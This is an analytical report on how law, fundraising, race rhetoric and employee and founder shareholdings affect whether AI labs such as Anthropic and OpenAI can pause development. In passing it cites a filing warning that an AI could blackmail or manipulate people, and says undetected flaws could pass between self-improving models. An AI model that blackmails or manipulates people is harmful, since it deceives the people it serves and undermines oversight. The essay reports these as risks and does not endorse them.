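People usually worry that bodies like the Trust and the Foundation will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think these bodies may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. The two researchers know of only one earlier company, an ice cream maker, that gave such a body power over profit-seeking investors.

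When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Customers and several American states retaliated against Unilever, which lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they opposed.

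Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's brief dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 in the same category. Two cases aren't much evidence, and neither involved a committee delaying one product for a few months, which would challenge investors much less than a boycott or a dismissal. But both suggest that people with money or scarce skills will look for a way around a body that has little besides legal power. Fried and Reiter add that if only one or two labs have such a body, the other labs will take the business it turns down.

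### What a stock market listing adds

A listed company must publish accounts every quarter and report certain major events within days. Gadinis expects this to make Anthropic more open, partly because investors will ask questions. But US law doesn't require a company to announce everything that might affect its share price, so a lab could stop a training run without immediately telling the market, unless a specific rule required disclosure or the silence made its earlier statements misleading.

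Shareholders often sue after a sharp fall in the share price, but a pause alone isn't fraud. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement that caused their loss. Suppose a board votes on 20 February to delay a model's release, and the chief executive says on 1 March that the release is on schedule. When the company admits the delay in April, the share price falls by 15%. Investors who bought in March have a plausible case. If the company had announced the delay in February, the price might have fallen just as far, but nobody would have bought on false information.

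The rules are stricter for the documents used to sell shares in a listing. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, the company is liable for an important false statement even if it made an honest mistake. Damages can't exceed the offer price minus what the shares are worth later. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the price settled at $70, those buyers could recover at most $13 a share, or nearly $13 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that by proving part of the fall had another cause. At the December price of $122.18, buyers who had paid $83 and still held their shares had lost nothing.

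Anthropic has reduced this risk by warning investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. An investor would struggle to claim later that a costly pause came without warning. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The general warning still covers a pause, but if managers already expect to make large sacrifices, vague language protects them less than a plain statement would.

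Securities law can also favour caution. A lab that tells investors it tests every model thoroughly, but secretly skips tests to meet a deadline, gives them grounds to sue if an accident lowers its share price.

Listing gives the new shareholders little power over how fast a lab moves. Anthropic warned buyers that they can't change the outcome of a vote and that its structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Shareholders therefore can't remove founders they find too cautious or restrain founders they find reckless. At Meta, activist shareholders spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings while the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported.

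Investors can still sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the lab raises less money from each new share and its employees' holdings lose value. These losses may influence managers more than losing a shareholder vote would. Axios wrote that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might by itself lead some investors to discount its stock.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

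A lab can pause on its own without breaking competition law, but the law becomes a problem when rivals agree to pause together. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will slow development only as part of such an agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to limit output as among the most serious violations, and usually find them illegal without considering the companies' reasons. Customers who paid more as a result can recover three times their losses, and executives can go to prison.

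A safety motive may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that question to Congress. An agreement to develop technology slowly can also break the law. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution-control equipment.

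The labs' position under antitrust law would depend on what they agreed. A promise that nobody will release a model before June looks like a limit on output. A shared safety test that leaves each lab to decide what to do about the results looks more like an industry standard, whose benefits courts weigh against the harm to competition. Agreements between these two are risky, such as one that nobody will release a model that fails the test. Even a public offer to stop if others stop could create legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can challenge an invitation to collude even if no rival accepts it.

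The labs can jointly ask the government to impose a pause, since competition law protects lobbying. If Congress or a regulator then orders them all to stop, they are obeying the law and need no agreement with one another. Without such an order, they would need some form of permission, and the existing kinds fit a pause imperfectly:

- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing.
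- Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against competition claims. It used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It would first have to find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
- Congress can write a specific exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. That exemption covers the exchange of warnings and wouldn't cover a joint decision to stop work.
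- European law exempts an agreement whose benefits outweigh its harm if consumers get a fair share of those benefits.

European regulators have both allowed and punished agreements of this general type. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers jointly stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes beyond the legal minimum. A pause in AI might resemble the washing-machine agreement if it kept dangerous products off the market. But its main benefit would be a lower chance of disaster. Nobody can measure that chance, so the benefit would be much harder to prove than a saving on electricity bills.

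The legal risk is therefore real, but a lab that doesn't want to slow down can also use it as an excuse. Competition law has never prevented a lab from pausing alone or from asking the government to stop all labs.

### Which limits are law, contract or commercial pressure

Labs created many of the limits on their own speed and can loosen some of them without asking a court or a legislature.

| Limit | What kind it is | Who could change it |
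|---|---|---|
| PBC directors' duty to balance, and their protection from suits | Law | Delaware's legislature |
| Honest disclosure to investors | Law | Congress and the securities regulator, within their powers |
| Ban on agreements between rivals to limit output | Law | Congress, or the government through an approved exemption |
| Voting rights of Anthropic's founders and Trust | Company charter and trust agreement, which courts enforce much like contracts | The founders with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
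| OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts on safety, and its committee's power to halt releases | Conditions agreed with public officials | OpenAI and the attorneys general |
| Computing bills and investors' milestones | Contract | The lab and its suppliers or investors |
| Approval of risk reports by Anthropic's board and Trust | Company policy | Anthropic |
| Falling share price, departing customers or staff | Commercial pressure | Nobody by decision |

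The legal limits mostly concern how a lab makes and announces its decision. Of the powers described here, the OpenAI safety committee's power comes closest to forcing a lab to wait, but it works only if the committee is willing to use it.

An article on LexBlog argues that even a stricter PBC law wouldn't cover sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint. A board may vote on whether to hold back a model for a year, but it is unlikely to vote on whether a team spends four weeks on testing instead of six. Shareholders, trustees and attorneys general may never learn that the team wanted more time.

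## How fundraising rewards claims about capability

Labs raise money years before they have the systems that would justify their valuations, so they have to forecast what their models will do and roughly when. Investors who believe the forecast pay more. The lab spends the money on computing, and in the next round it has to show progress towards what it forecast. A rival raising money from the same investors that year is under pressure not to forecast a later date. If a team gets four weeks for testing instead of six, the reason may be a date that its chief executive gave to investors.

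The forecasts and the prices are on record, but it is hard to tell how much one affects the other. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that in October 2026 some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after an event at which the company disclosed some of its finances. They were reacting to ordinary business figures and did not need to change their minds about AGI to lower the valuation.

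Investors also have a commercial reason to care about capability. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That figure overstates the revenue a lab would lose by delaying a model, since many customers who moved to a new model would presumably have kept paying for the old one. But prices fall quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. A lab may therefore have to promise better models even to investors with no interest in AGI.

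### The claim that leaders would become uncatchable

In spring 2023 Anthropic, then two years old, wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over the next two years. TechCrunch obtained its investor presentation and published extracts in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best models of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it within 18 months. It thought such models could start to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would then be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

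This claim adds a deadline to the winner-take-all premise. An investor who believed the claim could not wait until 2027 to see which labs were ahead, because by then the winners' shares would be expensive and the losers' worth little. By the end of 2023, Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion. The presentation may have helped, but both companies also wanted a large customer for their cloud services, so they may have promised the money without accepting the claim.

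The lead has since changed hands at least twice within about three months, in a generation of models that was supposed to settle which company would lead. According to the Wall Street Journal's spending figures, OpenAI overtook Anthropic among business customers after releasing GPT-6 in September 2026 but had fallen behind again by early December. Axios had warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, partly because Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion. Spending is an imperfect measure of whose model is best, but it is the one shareholders care about most.

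Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so a more generous reading of its prediction is that a small group would pull away from everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still lead, but models that anyone can download trail the labs' closed models by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites. The Chinese company Moonshot also sells one of its models at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. So far, the evidence is against the prediction that nobody could catch the leaders, though it could still come true because it concerned the generations after 2026.

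### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic's plan now depends on a different route to a lasting lead, recursive self-improvement. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic called this "closing the loop", the point at which AI agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humans May Soon Lose Control'*. By Mowshowitz's account of the S-1, Anthropic needs this plan to avoid losing to its rivals.

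That claim constrains managers more than the 2023 one, which described only a possible reward for investors. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that the business would fail unless it worked on automating AI research. Managers who later decide that this work is too dangerous will have to explain why the company no longer needs it.

The S-1 also gives reasons to slow down. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic said using AI to speed up research may make its models advance faster than its safety work. Flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for anyone to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic also acknowledged its precautions could make its models improve more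 slowly than those of less careful rivals. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Anthropic went further two weeks after the public filing. Its safety framework sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, to roughly double the earlier pace. On 2 November the company warned that it might be approaching the threshold. In its amendment of 10 November it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. The same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and Anthropic eventually sold shares at $83.

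That sequence is limited evidence, because many things can move the price of a new share in nine days. The announcement also had a downside for Anthropic, because crossing the threshold obliges it to consider closer monitoring of its models and stronger security. The claim has some outside support too. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. METR estimated that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without that growing role the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as in earlier years.

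Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that the offering made no sense if Anthropic was one lab among several, and that buyers had to believe it was about to win a race to superintelligence. This is too strong, since fast sales growth could support much of the offering price. But a buyer who reasons as Gruber describes will treat any sign of falling behind as a disaster.

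### How a target date binds a lab

On the day OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system able to carry out large research projects by itself. In the same broadcast, he put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail" and that the public ought to know about the goal anyway.

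No published contract term penalises OpenAI for missing the date, though one of Amazon's secret milestones may match it. The date can still put pressure on the company, because investors can't observe a lab's progress directly and will use whatever evidence they have. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors think a lab is equally likely to be strong, and worth $2 trillion, or weak, and worth $0.5 trillion, so they value it at $1.25 trillion. A strong lab meets its target 80% of the time and a weak one 20%.

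If the lab meets the target, investors raise their estimate of the probability that it is strong to 80% and value it at $1.7 trillion. If it misses, they lower the probability to 20% and the valuation to $800 billion. The lab then loses $450 billion in value because it missed a date it had named itself, although the technology may be only a few months late.

If the lab misses the date because it stopped for safety reasons, investors who believe this have learned nothing bad about its ability, so they should deduct only the cost of waiting. But a weak lab would also like to blame its delay on caution. The harder it is for investors to check the reason, the closer the loss from a safety pause gets to the full $450 billion.

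A target also affects who works at the lab. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, that perhaps only "double digits" of top people drive the biggest innovations in AI. Meta has reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses to rivals' researchers. When labs compete for so few people, an ambitious goal is a cheap way to attract those who want to work on it. It probably also puts off people who think the goal is dangerous, which would leave fewer colleagues to argue for a delay when the date gets close.

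Rivals also learn from OpenAI's date. A lab that expected to automate its research in 2029 now has reason to think it will be a year late. The lab should discount the date, since OpenAI gains from sounding confident, but can't safely ignore it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put a 60% chance on an AI system being able to create its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. The two forecasts may be close because the labs are responding to each other, or because they see similar results in their own research.

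### Talk of a race as a cause of racing

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual AI race from those of race rhetoric, which can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. If everyone describes AI as a contest for lasting advantage, caution looks like conceding, and people have less patience for discussing how to develop the technology safely. The rhetoric may also start a race, because people can begin racing when they hear that others are. The paper is mainly about states, but it notes that companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers.

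Their argument rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and later work complicates it. In *Mainframes* (2020), Imbrie and colleagues examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the question and argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, though American talk of one could still help to create it.

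Statements about the race are especially persuasive in fundraising documents, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action. A lab that tells investors it will lose without self-improving AI also gives its rivals good reason to suspect that it would never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that suspicion is one of the conditions under which a race sustains itself. The lab may say elsewhere that it would welcome a joint slowdown, but rivals then have to decide which statement to believe.

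### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Labs also warn that AI could kill people on a huge scale. Critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing", as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes, since a lab that calls its model dangerously powerful is also claiming that the model is very capable. The criticism gained force in June 2026, when Anthropic published its essay on self-improving AI days after filing confidentially to list its shares. Anthropic used the essay to call for the world to have the option of slowing down.

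The essay's evidence of danger would also have served as a sales pitch. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the labs, said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and called the proposal "cost-free". David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of comparing its technology to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead anyway. *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (Outlook Business) quotes both men. Mint pointed out that a market leader also has an interest in everybody else stopping.

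The pattern recurred in September, when Dario Amodei called for slower development. Ten days later, according to *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times, Anthropic released what it described as its most powerful model yet.

There is reason to doubt that the warnings are only marketing. Anthropic's leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell, and Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In 2025 he told Big Technology, in *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. That remark fits with his believing his own forecasts, though it could also have been marketing.

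Better evidence on whether fear sells shares comes from how Anthropic and its backers behaved when they were selling them. Mowshowitz found that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, making Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasize the danger in its prospectus. When Reuters reported the warnings in the draft, Byron Deeter, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, said on television that people were "just reacting to a draft". He would have had no reason to soften the warnings if he thought they raised the share price.

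The S-1's risk factors are weaker evidence of what the lab believes than their length suggests. They fill 93 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a lab would include this warning whether or not it believed it. Before the filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied such a passage with a disclaimer offering no guarantee against the collapse of civilisation.

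Some of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing come from being seen as dangerous. The company told investors it could face lawsuits and closer regulation if people believe its models manipulate them, even if no real harm occurs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. OpenAI has faced a similar problem. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, as KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported.

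The largest political setback in Anthropic's filing followed its refusal to allow the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or give up purchases. The dispute shows that Anthropic has risked losing business for a principle. It shows much less about the company's warnings about AI, all of which it could have issued while selling to the Pentagon.

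A sincere warning can also help a lab raise money. Anthropic has long held that it must build cutting-edge models to lead on safety, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023. On that view, the more dangerous AI is, the more important it becomes to fund a careful lab. Someone who believes this can honestly cite the danger when asking investors for money, while someone equally frightened who concludes that nobody should build the technology has nothing to offer them. Fundraising therefore favours the first person, so most of the sincere warnings the public hears from well-funded labs will include a reason to keep building.

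For the question of racing, what Amodei asks for matters more than whether he means it. Marcus is right that a conditional call for a slowdown requires little of a lab until its rivals accept it. But calling it "cost-free" goes too far, because such a call invites regulation that the lab might not like.

### What securities law does to forecasts

American law restricts what a company may say to build demand for its shares before a listing. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June, its notice gave no price, number of shares or forecast. The essay on self-improving AI came out the same week and reached far more people than the notice did. Rules about selling shares are hard to apply to an essay about AI policy.

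The rules for forecasts are strictest in the prospectus. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. It applies if the company labelled the forecast as one and gave specific, meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. It doesn't cover forecasts made in initial public offerings or by private companies. Listing therefore gives a lab more legal protection for its later forecasts, although the lab also gains many more shareholders who might sue.

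In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a prospectus isn't false merely because it proves wrong, though a company can be liable if it omits facts that undercut the opinion's basis. This helps explain why Anthropic used the phrase "we believe" to introduce its claim that AI will change the world economy more than industrialisation or electricity did.

Suppose that a listed lab has said it will automate its research by March 2028, and that its own tests now point to 2029. Its legal position depends heavily on its choice of words:

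| What the lab says | Likely position if investors sue |
|---|---|
| "AI will transform every industry" | Safe, because courts treat such claims as too vague to rely on |
| "We aim to automate our research by March 2028", with warnings that disclose the recent test results | Protected by the safe harbour |
| The same aim, with warnings that problems "could" arise | At risk, because the problems have already arisen |
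| "We are on schedule" | Exposed, because this is a false statement about the present |

The lab can avoid most of this risk by dropping the date and keeping the ambition. It can also borrow someone else's number. Anthropic cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 would be $22.5 trillion, and called it probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It thereby gave investors a very large figure as a minimum without making a forecast of its own. (The figure is only about a fifth of one year's world output, spread over several years, which is modest for something supposed to outdo industrialisation.)

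Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important information to selected investors must also give it to the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Once listed, Anthropic could no longer show a few funds a presentation like the one from 2023 and leave everyone else to learn of it from a leak. This should discourage exaggeration in private pitches, because customers, regulators and hostile analysts would see the same claims. Rivals would also see each forecast on the day investors received it.

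A listing probably changes how labs phrase their forecasts more than it changes the pressure those forecasts put on them. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that near-future models could automate much of AI development, while Clark's estimate of a 60% chance by the end of 2028 appeared elsewhere as his own opinion. OpenAI is private and has already announced its date. If it lists before March 2028, it will have to decide whether to repeat that date in a prospectus, where the safe harbour won't cover the forecast.

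## How staff and founder shareholdings affect caution

Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so staff also lose money when a lab misses its own forecast and its share price falls. The same staff would have to carry out a pause, or demand one if managers wanted to go ahead.

### How staff get shares and sell them

A lab may give an employee options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares later. The employee usually gains a firm right to either kind in stages over several years, a process called vesting. Someone who resigns normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest. At Anthropic, nothing vests in the first six months, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with a researcher who had just left.

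Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $48 billion of that had not yet vested. The unvested options average about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September, though early employees probably hold far more than recent hires.

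Before a company goes public, its staff can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Only people with at least two years' service qualified, and each could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

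A larger sale in April 2026 let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each. Seven months later Anthropic listed at $83, so those who sold in April received less than a third of the listing price. Staff who remember that will be slow to sell next time, leaving more of their wealth dependent on the lab.

After a company goes public, insiders usually still cannot sell their shares for a set period, under an agreement called a lock-up. Employees may therefore hold valuable shares for years without being able to choose when to sell.

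### What a falling price costs staff

In early 2025, Anthropic's share price was $5.61, adjusted for a later share split, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*. If a pause had frightened investors into cutting the price by 30%, an employee with 100,000 shares would have lost about $168,000. At the record price of $122.18 in December 2026, the same percentage fall would cost that employee about $3.7 million.

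The higher price also makes the employee less dependent on the money. Someone whose shares fall from $12.2 million to $8.6 million can still buy a house and stop working, while someone whose shares fall from $561,000 to $393,000 may not be able to. But this helps only employees who have sold some shares, because those who can't sell yet have a large fortune to worry about and little freedom to use it.

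Large falls also happen without any pause. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, its first close below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Investors were worried about sales by insiders, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, and only about 6% of the company's shares were trading freely. Staff who have seen a 27% fall in less than a week might hardly notice the effect of a one-month delay.

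When an engineer insists on more testing, the engineer bears only a tiny part of the resulting loss in share value, and colleagues bear nearly all the rest. Those colleagues might notice who asked for the testing, which could make a cautious employee unpopular even in a team where most people care about safety.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known conflict between a lab's board and its staff happened while OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy them at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation early that year. The shares were technically "profit participation units", claims on future profits that staff could sell much like shares.

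- **Friday 17 November.** The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.
- **The weekend.** Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and news reports said the share sale was in doubt. Late on Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.
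- **Monday 20 November.** Employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. It began with about 500 signatures and soon had more than 700, from a staff of about 770. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only one kept a seat.

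The share sale went ahead in early 2024, at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

#### How much the shares explain

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. If most of them had left, their units would have been worth very little, and investors in the planned sale also wanted him back. That December, employees anonymously told Business Insider that large sums had been at stake and that colleagues had pressed them to sign.

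Microsoft's offer makes the letter harder to interpret. Its chief technology officer said publicly that Microsoft would match OpenAI employees' pay. If that included the value of their units, they had little financial reason to save OpenAI, and the letter looks more like loyalty. If it didn't, they were trying to protect their wealth by threatening to leave, which would have destroyed it. The threat was still fairly safe to make, because each new signature made it less likely that anyone would have to leave.

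Loyalty probably mattered as well. Most employees had joined under Altman, who held no direct stake in the company. The directors also made it easy to side with him by refusing to explain their decision. In their letter, employees alleged that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees who had joined because they believed in the mission could object to that even if they owned no units.

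The number of signatures also suggests more than one motive. More than nine in ten employees signed, including many who had joined that year and could have had few vested units, although their unvested units might have become very valuable. The best test would be to compare how people with large and small holdings behaved, but nobody has published such a comparison. The pending sale probably explains much of the urgency, but less of the anger at the board, which had given staff no reason to accept the loss.

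A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The staff therefore did not defeat a safety pause, and they might react differently to a board that kept the chief executive, published alarming test results and asked for a three-month pause.

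If Anthropic's staff can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Mowshowitz concluded, they could have a formal say in a dispute over a pause. Their choice of whether to support the Trust would also affect their own savings.

### OpenAI's former exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI could financially penalize even former employees for criticizing it. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose their vested units. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

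Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales, without which their units were very hard to sell.

As the valuation rose, people who held units had more money to lose by speaking out. Units worth $500,000 at the start of 2023 were worth about $1.5 million by the end of the year. This matters for racing because outsiders often learn of rushed tests or broken promises only when someone leaves and describes them.

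After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where those promises were mutual.

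That ended the threat in the contract. Former employees who still hold shares can nevertheless lose money if their criticism lowers the price.

### Resignations over safety in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but they don't seem to have stopped him from criticising both companies.

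In his resignation post, Coxon said the two labs were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wanted companies to coordinate and thought even a temporary pause in improving their models might be necessary. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared competitive pressure would lead people to skip oversight later, so his resignation is better evidence of what one insider expected than of what the company had done.

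Mills noted that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Vesting may keep worried researchers in their jobs until they receive their shares. They may also have become worried only recently, or have been unable to afford to leave until they had the money. Each explanation could be true of different people, and a list of resignations can't distinguish between them, because it leaves out everyone who was worried and stayed.

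Some staff speak up without leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. In July, staff of several labs had signed a public letter about pacing AI development. Shareholdings therefore don't reliably silence people. Staff still risk less money by signing a letter that asks every lab to slow down than by demanding that their own lab do so first, since a joint slowdown needn't put their lab's shares at a disadvantage.

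### What the founders have pledged

The founders would lose the most if the share price fell, and they also have the votes to order a pause. Mint's *IPO* reports that Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million shares before the listing and that five of his six co-founders held slightly more. Amodei sold 3.4 million of his shares in the listing for about $280 million. At the record December price, his remaining shares were worth about $29 billion.

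Each founder has pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy, according to the S-1 as reported by IBTimes UK, though La Nación describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth. If Amodei keeps the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price costs him about $580 million and the causes he supports about $2.3 billion.

The founders' pledge to donate money weakens their selfish reason to avoid a pause, but a founder who cares about the causes it would fund still has a reason to want a high share price. Someone who believes the money will save lives may even feel worse about losing it than someone who planned to keep it. The pledge also isn't legally binding, so the founders can revoke it.

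Anthropic has separately put shares equal to 5% of the fully diluted total into a public benefit fund that it owns. The shares were worth about $103 billion at the record price. The board may add more under a framework based on share-price milestones, so the fund could also grow faster if the price stays high.

A better argument for the founders' independence is that they are already rich. Amodei could lose 90% of the value of his remaining shares, give away 80% of what was left and still have more than $500 million, plus the proceeds from the shares he sold. If he refuses to pause, he is more likely to be thinking of Anthropic's position in the race, or of his staff, than of his own finances.

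### Anthropic's first year on the stock market

Anthropic's staff will be able to sell their shares in stages. The dates below come from *Anthropic Aktie*, and the later steps come from Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The amounts are approximate because the Financial Express article used the prospectus from before Anthropic enlarged the offering. They are upper limits on what holders may sell, and many holders will keep their shares.

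| When | Shares that holders may newly sell, at most |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | 353 million each |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| Five later dates, up to 69 days after those results | 474 million each |
| After first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3 billion |
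| Four later dates, up to 76 days after those results | 449 million each |
| Six dates after second-quarter results | About 3.1 billion in total |
| After third-quarter results, or a year after the prospectus at the latest | 1.9 billion |

Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the annual results. If the first day's 315 million shares were 10% of what staff, former staff and others in the same group held, the group held about 3.15 billion shares. The 90% they couldn't yet sell was worth about $346 billion at the record price. A 10% fall would have cost them nearly $35 billion on paper, almost three times the cash Anthropic would use in six months of flat sales.

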